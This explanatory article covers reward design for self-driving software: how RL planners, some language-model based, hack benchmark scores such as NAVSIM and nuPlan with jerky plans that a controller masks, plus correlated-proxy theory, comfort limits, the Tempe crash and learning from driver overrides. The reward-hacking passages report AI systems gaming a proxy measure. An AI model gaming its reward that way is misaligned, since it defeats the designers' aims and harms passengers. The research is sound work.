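Researchers now often train driving software directly on benchmark scores, which makes the benchmark's formula the reward. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined several recent planners, which are programs that propose the car's path for the next few seconds. A simulated controller then steers and brakes to follow that path.

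In the first version of NAVSIM, the weighted average gives progress and time to collision a weight of 5 each and comfort a weight of 2. Comfort is pass or fail, and only 0.14% of the results that Zhu and colleagues examined failed. A smoother ride therefore earns almost no extra reward in training, whatever the weight on comfort.

The table compares four planners, all first trained to imitate human driving, before and after reinforcement learning. The last column comes from a harder set of scenes and a separate comfort test, which compares the motion produced by consecutive plans.

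| Planner | NAVSIM score | Comfort across consecutive plans |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.764 → 0.329 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.769 → 0.204 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.813 → 0.342 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.604 → 0.653 |

A car's controller can smooth out a rough plan, so the ride may be less rough than the plan. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². The controller smoothed out most of this increase, so the simulated car's peak acceleration along the road rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². Passengers feel only the car's motion, so the harm to their comfort depends on whether a real car's controller would smooth the plans as well as the simulated one did.

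The controller's smoothing also limits how well a better comfort score can detect jittery plans. Zhu and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail comfort test with three graded ones and rescored DiffusionDrive v2, a planner whose planned headings were much more jittery than those of its imitation-trained predecessor. DiffusionDrive v2 still scored higher than its predecessor on all three, because the graded tests, like the original, measured motion after the controller had smoothed it.

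On nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised the overall score of another planner, Plan-R1, by 0.034 when other vehicles replayed recordings and by 0.067 when they reacted to it. The average peak in longitudinal jerk also rose, by 0.14 and 0.21 m/s³ respectively, while the pass-or-fail comfort score barely changed. These increases in jerk are small compared with the 2.6 m/s³ that de Winkel and colleagues quote for everyday driving, and passengers might not notice them. But even a larger increase would not have lowered the comfort score as long as the car stayed within the comfort limits.

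The controller can also hide faults in a planned path by correcting them. Zhu and colleagues ran 288 scenes with the usual controller, then again with the car moving exactly as each plan specified. With the controller, reinforcement learning raised ReCogDrive-2B's score by 0.218 and Qwen-Drive's by 0.136. Without it, the same training lowered their scores by 0.236 and 0.388, respectively.

In earlier runs without the controller, Qwen-Drive repeatedly delayed slowing down. About 83% of its plans had the car slowing between half a second and one second ahead, so a designer looking at a single plan would usually have seen a car about to slow down. But Qwen-Drive made a new plan every half second, and on average each new plan set a speed 2.2 m/s higher than the previous plan had set for the same moment. The researchers did not establish how much these revisions contributed to the lower scores.

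NoRD is an exception. Its score and comfort both improved, and its gain remained without the controller. It chooses from a fixed set of paths based on human driving, which may have kept it from finding strange ones. It also started from a lower score, so it had more room to improve.

Designers can close some loopholes before training begins. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a benchmark that compares a planned path with up to three human-rated paths. The benchmark checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so a plan could stray from the rated paths in between without losing points. For training, the researchers added checks at one, two and four seconds. The benchmark also uses whichever rated path gives the plan its best score, which could teach a policy to aim for the easiest one. The training version instead averages over the rated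 paths, weighted only by their ratings. The researchers still report results on the original benchmark, so the policy is not trained on exactly the score used to evaluate it.

### Why a good measure can stop working

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a general explanation. Designers choose a measure because it tracks what they want in the driving they have seen or can imagine. Among human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed looks like a good measure of traffic flow. But a policy trained on that measure can drive in ways that human drivers almost never do, such as stopping indefinitely on a slip road, and higher average speeds then no longer go with shorter commutes.

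One definition of reward hacking depends on a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy trained on this proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A mediocre policy is therefore not reward hacking if it still earns more true reward than the base policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes absurd proxies, such as a reward for crashing.

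The choice of base policy matters when measuring how well a faulty reward correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found that most of their faulty rewards correlated positively with the true reward, even when policies exploited them. The exception was the average-velocity reward, which correlated negatively across runs of their trained policies. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for average speed when they compared individual moments of simulated human driving. The two teams calculated the correlation differently, which may explain the difference, but a measure that works for human drivers could also fail for a trained policy.

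Jerk could fail in the same way. It probably tracks discomfort in ordinary driving, where hard braking is usually abrupt too. But a policy trained to avoid jerk could brake hard with little jerk by increasing the braking slowly and then holding it. This would count as reward hacking if it left passengers worse off overall than ordinary driving does.

### Staying close to ordinary driving

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward changes when a policy moves away from the base policy:

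true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Both gains are in standard deviations, measured under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. It is zero when they match and grows quickly when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does.

Suppose the base policy brakes hard in 1% of moments and the new policy does so in 10%, with all other behaviors in the same relative proportions. Then χ² is 0.82. If *r* is 0.8, the proxy reward has to improve by more than 0.54 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement in the true reward. If the new policy brakes hard half the time, χ² is 24 and the proxy has to improve by about three standard deviations. If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement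 in the true reward.

The remedy is to train on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². The penalty must be larger when the correlation is weaker. It depends on the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions, because small differences in action can add up. For example, a car that accelerates slightly more than a human driver at every moment will soon be going much faster. Calculating χ² exactly is impractical, so the researchers train a second neural network to tell the two policies' driving apart and use its output to estimate χ².

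They tested this on Pan and colleagues' merging task, with average speed as the proxy. The base policy, a standard model of human driving, earned a true reward of −2,280. Training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward to −57,380. Training with the penalty raised it to −1,150, close to the −930 of a policy trained directly on the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the earlier team chose the penalty size that gave the best true reward. Designers could not do this in practice, because they do not have the true reward. In the paper's description of the task, the proxy and the true reward penalized acceleration equally and differed only in how they measured progress, so the good result does not show that the method would protect comfort.

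To use the method for comfort, a designer would need a base policy that passengers already like. Staying close to human driving would tend to preserve the way people brake, but the students in Basu and colleagues' study preferred a more defensive style than their own. A recording of smooth, defensive driving might be a better base than one of average drivers.

### Training for the worst case

Liu and colleagues keep the same definition of reward hacking but train the policy differently. They consider every possible true reward that has a correlation of *r* with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They reduce this to a formula for the gain that the policy can count on:

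guaranteed true gain = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

The main change is in the last square root, where the proxy gain offsets part of the penalty for departing from the base policy. If the policy that brakes hard in 10% of moments raises the proxy reward by 0.7 standard deviations and *r* is 0.8, Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees a true gain of 0.20 standard deviations, and the new one guarantees 0.22.

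In simulations, including the traffic task, policies trained this way did better under the worst-case reward than those trained with the earlier method, and remained competitive on the true reward. Part of the improvement came from training the second network more thoroughly. When Liu and colleagues also did this for the earlier method, its policies spent much less time in situations the base policy never reached.

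Both methods still need a value for *r*. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the best one. They tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic. For comfort, designers could perhaps estimate *r* by asking passengers to rate ordinary rides and comparing the ratings with the comfort term.

A second version of the method suits the usual driving reward better. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown weights. Training produces both a policy and the worst-case weights, which show a designer which features leave the policy most vulnerable. This version did best when the list of features was right, but its performance dropped when Liu and colleagues evaluated it with features that were missing during training. The more general version still performed well in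 that test. A designer who listed only speed, acceleration and jerk would have no protection against late braking or narrow gaps.

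## Should comfort be a penalty, a limit or a lower priority?

A pedestrian steps into the road 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s). To stop in time, the car has to brake at 4.9 m/s² or more, much harder than most passengers like. A car trained with a comfort penalty can brake that hard and receive a lower reward. A car with a comfort limit of 3 m/s² hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph. A third design ranks safety above progress and progress above comfort. It rejects every response that ends in a collision, and uses comfort only to choose the gentlest of the stops that take equally long.

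On an empty road, the limit looks better because it guarantees that acceleration never exceeds 3 m/s². A penalty allows harsh acceleration whenever the time saved is worth more than the penalty, and a strict ranking allows it whenever it saves any time.

### What a penalty can do

A comfort penalty doesn't require defining an emergency. If the penalty grows with the harshness of braking, the car brakes only as hard as the danger justifies, and the same formula covers a red light 100 m away and a child at the kerb.

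Rothenhäusler and colleagues object that the best policy under a penalty will break the comfort limits whenever an evasive manoeuvre gains more reward than it loses, so a penalty cannot reliably mark any action as unacceptable. This is an advantage when the car must avoid a pedestrian, but a fault when the gain is a few seconds of travel time. A designer can raise the comfort weight to stop the car from driving harshly to save time, but must then raise the collision penalty too, or the higher weight will also discourage emergency braking.

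Each new term in the reward has to be balanced against the others. De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, argue that penalties get harder to manage as the number of constraints grows. They also find it difficult to choose good penalties for manoeuvres that last many time steps, such as lane changes.

### Taking the harsh actions away

In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler and colleagues put the comfort limits into the simulator, so the policy cannot select an action that breaks them. They used the normal profile and the looser aggressive profile of the Occupant's Preference Metric.

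Every tenth of a second, the policy picks one of seven accelerations and one of 13 steering rates. Before each choice, the simulator works out which combinations would keep the ride within the limits. It applies the jerk limit first. With a limit of 2 m/s³, for example, a car accelerating at 1 m/s² must stay between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s² in the next step. The acceleration limit may then narrow that range.

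Steering is more complicated, because lateral acceleration depends on speed as well as on the angle of the front wheels:

lateral acceleration ≈ speed² × tan(steering angle) / wheelbase

For a car with a 3 m wheelbase and a lateral limit of 2 m/s², the largest permitted steering angle is 13.5° at 5 m/s, 3.4° at 10 m/s and 0.9° at 20 m/s. Acceleration changes the next speed, which in turn changes how much steering is allowed. The simulator therefore tests 17 steering rates, finds the range of accelerations permitted with each, and keeps the largest rectangle of permitted combinations. Every action in this rectangle is acceptable, although some acceptable actions fall outside it.

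The simplest way to use this rectangle is to keep the original grid of actions and clip any command that falls outside the rectangle. Suppose the 13 steering rates run from −30 to 30 degrees per second in steps of five, and the limits at the current speed allow only −4 to 4. Clipping turns the six negative rates into −4 and the six positive rates into 4, and leaves zero unchanged, so the policy has three steering commands instead of 13, just when it needs fine control. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this grid collapse.

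Their alternative spreads all 13 commands across the permitted range at every step. The middle command repeats the previous action if the limits still allow it, and the outermost commands are at the edges of the range. The drawback is that the same command means different things at different speeds, so the policy also receives the edges of the rectangle and the previous action as inputs.

The researchers trained policies on 80,000 recorded traffic scenes and tested them on another 10,000. Each policy drove all the vehicles in a scene for up to 9.1 seconds.

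| Limits | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive, clipped grid | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Aggressive, adaptive grid | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Normal, clipped grid | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Normal, adaptive grid | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

Without limits, the policies exceeded even the aggressive envelope on well over a quarter of their steps, mostly because of lateral jerk. The worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. Adding limits nearly eliminated violations, and the largest remaining overshoot was 0.26%.

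The adaptive grid had a small advantage over clipping, though clipping led to fewer collisions under the normal limits. A policy that chose jerk from a fixed, conservative grid did slightly worse than both under either profile. Jerk changes a car's position only through acceleration and then speed, which makes it harder for a policy to learn which command caused which result.

### Is the cost small?

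With the adaptive grid, comfort limits more than tripled the collision rate, from about 5 in 1,000 vehicles without limits to 17 with aggressive limits and 23 with normal ones. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that the limits do little harm, because the aggressive profile lowered goal completion by less than two percentage points, but passengers are unlikely to see the extra collisions as a minor drawback of a smoother ride.

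The researchers reasonably reply that the collision figure for the unconstrained car is too low. Their simulator lets a car go from full braking to full throttle in a tenth of a second, and a real car would have had some of the collisions the simulated car avoided this way. A fairer baseline would keep the physical limits of tyres and brakes and remove only the comfort limits. The increase in collisions would then probably be smaller, though nobody has measured by how much.

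The limits are also unlikely to be the main reason for the collisions. At a collision rate of 1.65% per drive of at most 9.1 seconds, a car would crash about once every nine minutes. People drive within the aggressive limits all the time and crash far less often, mainly because they anticipate hazards and slow down early. A policy that anticipated hazards as well should lose much less by giving up last-second swerves, but until then a comfort limit removes a response the policy depends on.

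The limits did not make the driving gentle, either. Under the aggressive profile, the adaptive policy spent about 74% of its steps in the band between the normal and aggressive acceleration limits. The training reward covered only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, so it gave the policy no incentive to accelerate more gently. Because none of the policies had a comfort penalty, the study compares limits with no treatment of comfort and cannot show whether a limit works better than a penalty. Rothenhäusler and colleagues see the two as complementary, with the limit ruling out extremes and the reward setting the style within it.

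De Cooman and Suykens build their limits into whole manoeuvres instead of single actions. A master policy chooses from a set of predefined speed and steering manoeuvres, each with its own safety and comfort constraints, and the car follows the chosen manoeuvre until it is complete. In their simulated motorway traffic, the most flexible version, which selects speed and steering manoeuvres separately, outperformed policies that chose individual actions. Comfort constraints therefore don't have to make driving worse overall, at least on motorways, where predefined manoeuvres are usually enough.

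### Limiting the average ride

Constrained reinforcement learning offers a milder kind of limit. The designer sets a budget, *d*, for the expected total of some cost over a drive, and training looks for the policy with the highest return that stays within it. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) gives the usual formulation, in which the policy minimizes the following expression while a multiplier, λ, maximizes it:

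−(expected return) + λ × (expected cost − d)

The multiplier works like a penalty weight that adjusts itself. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how it rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls once the policy is within it. Both papers apply the method to safety, but it could equally be used to limit discomfort.

Suppose the car minimizes its time on the simple 150 m trip, with a budget of 28.3 m²/s³ for the integral of squared acceleration. The solution is the same 21.2-second drive as before, with a peak acceleration of 2 m/s², and λ settles at 0.25. A designer who penalized squared acceleration with a weight of 0.25 and time with a weight of 1 would get the same drive. The advantage of the budget is that it stays the same when other parts of the reward change. If the designer doubled the reward for saving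 time, λ would double too, and the ride would feel the same.

But the budget applies to the average across trips. Suppose half the trips are 150 m and half are 600 m. A single multiplier applies to both, and it settles at 0.43, which gives every trip a peak acceleration of 1.53 m/s². The long trips exceed the budget by a third, and the short ones fall far enough below it to bring the average back to the limit. In the same way, nine rides with no hard jolts and one with 20 would satisfy an average limit of two per ride.

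Researchers have several remedies for this in safety problems. One limits the average over only the worst outcomes, which for comfort might mean the roughest 5% of rides. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes two others. The first gives each situation its own multiplier, so a calm stretch of road cannot offset a rough one. The second is a safety layer that estimates how each action would affect the cost and replaces an unacceptable action with the nearest acceptable one. This is close to clipping, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that such corrections can also cause grid collapse.

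### The one-second delay in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car with limits on hard braking, operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, describes how the car handled emergencies.

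Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the danger remained afterwards and braking within both limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent one, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

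Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because of false alarms, in which the system detected a hazard that did not exist and might have made an extreme manoeuvre in response. This is a serious concern because needless hard braking can injure passengers or cause a rear-end crash. Uber relied on the operator to handle real emergencies.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 43 mph, and suppression began. The alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the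 woman at 39 mph.

The woman was about 22 m away when the system recognized the emergency. A car traveling at 43 mph needs about 27 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², even if the full force applies instantly. The system therefore could not avoid the crash within its own limits, and its rules prohibited hard braking in such cases. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. In theory, braking that hard would have stopped the car in about 21 m if the full force had applied instantly.

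The jerk limit mattered as well as the delay. At 5 m/s³, the same threshold that Gigaflow uses for comfort, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² of braking. If the system had started braking at once, within its limits, the impact speed would have been 30 to 35 mph by a rough calculation, depending on how much the car was already slowing for a planned turn. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, it would have been 21 to 23 mph.

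The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a mobile phone, rather than these limits, as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. In Uber's simulation, later software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

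The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be technically reasonable in a system under development, but found that combining this with a policy of not braking when a crash was unavoidable reduced safety. Uber had also removed another safeguard by disabling the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, to avoid possible radar interference. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe.

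### Ranking safety, progress and comfort

A ranking avoids one fault in Uber's design because it still identifies a preferable option when every option is bad. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that the self-driving company nuTonomy used. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a drive violates it, with zero for full compliance, and the rulebook specifies which rules take priority. Better compliance with a lower-priority rule cannot justify a worse violation of a higher-priority one.

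Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out the concept of an infeasible situation. Their example rule for unavoidable collisions measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so the car tries to hit people as slowly as possible. In Tempe, a rule like this would have favoured braking hard as soon as the system recognized the danger, whether or not the car could have stopped.

The researchers' illustration for a robotaxi ranks human safety highest and comfort and progress lowest. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and the researchers estimated that covering driving in Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They considered the order of the groups open to discussion, except for human safety.

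*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) builds a similar order into the reward itself using a reward automaton, a small set of states that each have their own rule for adding or subtracting reward. In normal driving, the rewards for safety, progress and comfort all grow steadily. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the safety reward falls and the other two stop growing. The comfort reward falls when acceleration or turning exceeds 80% of its maximum, but only while the car is safe and getting closer to its goal.

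A car therefore receives a comfort penalty for braking hard without reason but not for braking hard to avoid an obstacle, which is the best argument for the design. The design has a drawback in dense traffic, where another vehicle is often close. Once the car is in the unsafe state, the comfort term no longer distinguishes between braking a little and braking as hard as possible.

Gu can test the order before training with a model checker, a program that examines every state a simplified model of the car can reach. One check tests whether progress and comfort rewards could ever outweigh the penalty for being unsafe. The checks took less than 20 seconds in total and helped correct weights that had let accumulated progress outweigh that penalty. In a simulated left turn, training took 15 seconds with the automaton and 311 seconds with an ordinary reward function, but the difference nearly disappeared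 when Gu removed unsafe actions before training. These times don't show whether the ride was smoother.

### One second against any amount of discomfort

A strict ranking of progress and comfort handles ordinary trips badly, whichever comes first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* defines a strict ranking as one in which even a minute gain in the first priority outweighs a large gain in the second. If progress ranks first, saving one second justifies any discomfort that does not endanger anyone. On the empty 150 m road, a car that can accelerate and brake at 6 m/s² would do both at full force and finish in 10 seconds. If comfort ranks first, the car never sets off, because a slower trip is always slightly gentler.

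As a lower priority, comfort matters only when two drives tie on every higher priority, and exact ties in travel time are rare. Designers can create more ties by loosening the progress rule. For example, if every trip of 25 seconds or less counts as full compliance, all such trips tie on progress, and the car selects the gentlest, which takes the full 25 seconds and peaks at 1.44 m/s². This is probably how a ranking works best for passengers, since it matches a request such as "get me there by nine, as smoothly as you can". But the designer has to choose the time limit, and a car that is running late will again reduce the delay regardless of discomfort.

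In Censi and colleagues' rulebooks, designers can also give two rules the same rank and merge them into a weighted sum. Progress and comfort could share the lowest rank, below safety and traffic law. The car could not then accept more danger to save time or improve comfort, but the designer would still have to decide how much discomfort a given time saving justifies.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, turn the whole hierarchy into a weighted sum. They scale the objectives to a common range and multiply the weight by a fixed fraction at each step down. With a fraction of one half, progress would have a weight of 1, lane position and target speed 0.5, and comfort 0.25. They avoid putting progress last, as rulebooks often do, because a policy that gains little from moving may learn to stay parked. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, their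 reward reduced collisions by 21% on average compared with other rewards. Much of the design effort went into a new measure of risk, so the reduction may not be due to the ranking. In this design, enough extra progress will still outweigh comfort.

The right order of priorities can change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, has separate rules for progress, jerk, longitudinal acceleration and lateral acceleration, and lets users reorder whole groups of rules. For an ambulance on duty, progress might rank above some traffic rules. Similarly, comfort could rank higher in a taxi when a passenger feels sick.

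### When may the car break the limit?

The three designs can work together. A car could observe a strict comfort limit in ordinary driving, use a penalty to choose a gentle style within it, and drop the limit when someone is in danger. Gigapixel's teacher policy already combines a limit with a penalty. Rowe and colleagues let it choose only sideways jerks of −4, 0 or 4 m/s³, so it cannot command a sharper swerve, whatever the reward. Emergency braking stays available, as in Gigaflow, but incurs a comfort penalty.

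An exception for emergencies requires the car to recognize an emergency. If it drops the comfort limit too readily, it brakes hard for shadows and plastic bags, which Uber was trying to prevent. If it waits until it is certain, it may not have room to stop. A penalty handles uncertainty more smoothly because a policy can weigh the discomfort of braking against the probability of a crash, if it estimates that probability well and the weights are sensible.

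Uber's experience after the crash suggests that the fear of false alarms may have been exaggerated. Uber shortened the suppression period in stages before removing it, and reported no increase in hard braking for nonexistent hazards. But at the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 45 mph, the car would have to react to objects much farther away, where its sensors are more likely to be wrong.

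## What does a driver's override say about the reward?

Penalties, limits and rankings all depend on numbers that a designer chooses without knowing who will be in the car. In a supervised car, the driver's overrides supply some of that missing information. A driver who presses the accelerator when the car slows for a yellow light has chosen a different plan over the car's, which is evidence about how this driver weighs time against comfort. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could have caused the press.

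### The noisy-choice model

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback as choices. Their model needs a list of the options the person had and the behaviour that each option leads to. For an override, the options are to step in or to do nothing. People sometimes pick the worse option, so the model only makes better options more likely:

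probability of an option = exp(β × its reward) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and at very high values the person always chooses correctly. With two options, only the difference in reward matters:

probability of overriding = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gain from overriding))

Suppose that pressing the accelerator saves 4 seconds and adds 2 units of discomfort, and that the driver is one of two types.

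| | Time-first driver | Comfort-first driver |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each second saved | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Cost of each unit of discomfort | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gain from pressing | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Probability of pressing, with β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

If both types of driver were equally likely before the press, then by Bayes' rule the press raises the probability that the driver is time-first from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 77%.

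Some presses have nothing to do with the weights. If the driver's choice is a coin flip in 30% of cases, the two probabilities of pressing become 0.77 and 0.34, and a press raises the probability that the driver puts time first only to 69%.

The answer also depends on β. Without the coin flips, the same press gives 57% if β is 0.2 and 95% if β is 3. A designer cannot infer β from the override alone, because tripling β has the same effect as tripling both of the driver's weights.

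The inference also depends on which options the driver is assumed to have had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer who has to guess them may guess wrong. Suppose the driver could also have pressed more gently, saving 2 seconds and adding half a unit of discomfort. The hard press would then raise the probability to 80%, because the driver rejected a smoother way to save time. The choice of control may also be informative. A driver who switches the system off when a touch of the accelerator would have changed the car's speed may have a more serious complaint.

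### When the driver does nothing

Under the same model, a driver who lets the car stop is probably comfort-first, and letting it stop is stronger evidence of the driver's type than pressing is. Time-first drivers let the car stop 12% of the time and comfort-first drivers 73% of the time, so the probability that the driver is time-first falls from 50% to 14%.

That result is suspicious because the model leaves out the effort of overriding, so a driver with nothing to gain would override half the time. Suppose we subtract 1.5 points from the reward for overriding to account for moving a foot to the pedal and taking responsibility for the outcome. A press then raises the probability that the driver is time-first to 89%, and doing nothing lowers it only to 29%.

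Overrides also fail to reveal small annoyances, because overriding takes effort. Suppose the car brakes slightly too hard at 40 stops a week, and each stop causes half a point of discomfort. A driver who always chose the better option would never override, since overriding would bother them more than the hard stop, yet the week's discomfort adds up to 20 points. The same driver would override to prevent a single 2-point jolt if they could. A system that learned only from overrides would therefore fix the jolt but not the hard braking, which causes more discomfort in total.

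Overrides probably reveal impatience more readily than dislike of jerk. The driver often cannot prevent a sudden jerk, and overriding after it improves only the rest of the manoeuvre. When the car approaches a green light too slowly, however, the driver has several seconds to notice and override.

### From a push to new weights

This way of learning began with robots that people could push. A robot traditionally treated a push as a disturbance and returned to its planned path when the person let go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that people usually push a robot because its objective is wrong. They modelled a push as a noisy choice that improves the robot's behaviour but costs the person effort. The robot estimates the whole path the person wanted by spreading the push smoothly along its planned path, and then updates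 its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

A feature is a measurable quantity such as travel time, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose the car at the yellow light starts with the comfort-first weights and α is 0.05. The press cuts travel time by 4 seconds, so the penalty per second rises from 0.25 to 0.45. It also adds 2 units of discomfort, so the penalty per unit falls from 1 to 0.9. Carrying on now scores the same as stopping, and after a second press it scores one point more. If nobody intervenes, the two paths are identical, so the weights don't change.

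Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people and a robot arm that carried a cup badly. It tilted the cup, lifted it too high above the table or passed it over a laptop. With learning on, people used less force and spent less time correcting the arm in all three tasks. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 without learning, but did not find it more predictable.

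The task was easier than driving because the researchers showed each participant the desired path beforehand, and the robot's objective contained only two features, both relevant. Bajcsy and colleagues also say that preferences about the timing of a motion would need a different approach. That is a serious gap for a car, since a driver's complaint is often that it brakes too early or too late.

### What one override cannot settle

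The update rule assumes that a driver who presses the accelerator disagrees with the weights. But the press has at least five possible explanations, and they require different fixes.

| What was wrong | What happened at the yellow light | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A weight | This driver values time more than the reward does | The balance between time and comfort |
| A missing term | A van was close behind and might not have stopped | Add a term for following traffic |
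| Perception | The yellow light was for another lane | The software that recognizes lights |
| The route | The car was slowing for a turn the driver did not want | The navigation |
| The driver | The driver misjudged how long the yellow would last | Nothing |

All of these except the last can cause the same press repeatedly, so treating them as random noise understates the problem. Suppose the van makes getting through the light worth an extra 3 points to either type of driver. A time-first driver would then press 99% of the time and a comfort-first driver 88%, so a press would raise the probability that the driver is time-first from 50% to only 53%. A system with no term for traffic behind the car would still put that probability at 77%.

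Drivers report several of these causes. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), 17 people used a speed-control system on their daily commutes and noted why they took over. Their reasons included correcting wrong sensor information, leaving the conditions the system was designed for, and making adjustments to suit their own wishes.

Even a genuine preference can be hard to infer from pedal presses. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) describe a driver whose car slowed for two successive drops in the speed limit. The driver pressed the accelerator four times, and the system returned to its planned speed after each press. In a note, the driver asked for later and smoother deceleration. If the noisy-choice model treated the presses as four independent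 choices like the one at the yellow light, it would assign a 99% probability to the driver being time-first. But the presses were a single complaint, partly about comfort. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), a paper on robots, criticizes earlier methods for treating connected corrections as separate events.

Overrides also come late, and drivers tend to overreact, so Schwager and colleagues adjust the driver's input instead of copying it. Their algorithm stretches each pedal press backwards along the road by half its length, up to three seconds, so a press lasting 40 m starts 20 m earlier. It then averages the resulting speeds with the car's original ones, smooths them, and uses the result as the plan for the next trip on that road. In a driving-simulator study with 43 people, satisfaction rose significantly and participants intervened less often.

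This method doesn't require knowing why the driver pressed, but what it learns applies to only one stretch of road. That may suit many drivers, who tend to intervene at particular bends but not at similar ones. Because of this tendency, no single pair of weights for time and comfort would reproduce what they want everywhere.

### Asking the driver why

A driver can rule out many of these explanations with a few words. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the driver speaks while correcting the car. If the car passes too close to traffic cones and the driver steers away, the correction may also take the car out of its lane and towards a puddle. A rule that learns from steering alone changes the weights on all three features. The words "stay away from the cones" identify which feature the driver meant to correct.

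A language model first marks which features the driver's words concern. A second call to a language model estimates how much each weight should change and how clearly the words imply that change. The system then combines speech and steering:

change in weight = (1 − k) × change implied by the steering + k × change implied by the words

The value of *k* is close to 1 when the words are clear and close to 0 when they are vague. Suppose the steering alone would raise the weight on cones by 0.5 and the words suggest raising it by 1. A clear instruction with a *k* of 0.9 raises the weight by 0.95, and a vague "be careful" with a *k* of 0.1 raises it by 0.55. The system shrinks the change implied by the steering almost to nothing for features that the words do not concern.

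Abi Nader and colleagues first tested this in a driving simulator with simulated drivers whose true weights they knew. On a road with a cone and a puddle, the average error in the learned weights was 0.594 from steering alone and 0.076 with QuickLAP, although QuickLAP's error varied widely with the wording. Using speech only to pick out the relevant features gave an error of 0.303. This means much of the improvement came from the suggested size of the change. Learning from speech without adding the steering to the update worked about as well as the full method in these simulations.

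Real drivers spoke less precisely. Fifteen people used a steering wheel and their own words to teach a simulated car. Some said things like "move to the right lane", which did not match any of the car's features, and one said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. Here the full method had a lower error than steering or speech alone, and participants preferred it to both. They found it easier to understand than learning from steering alone, but not significantly easier to use.

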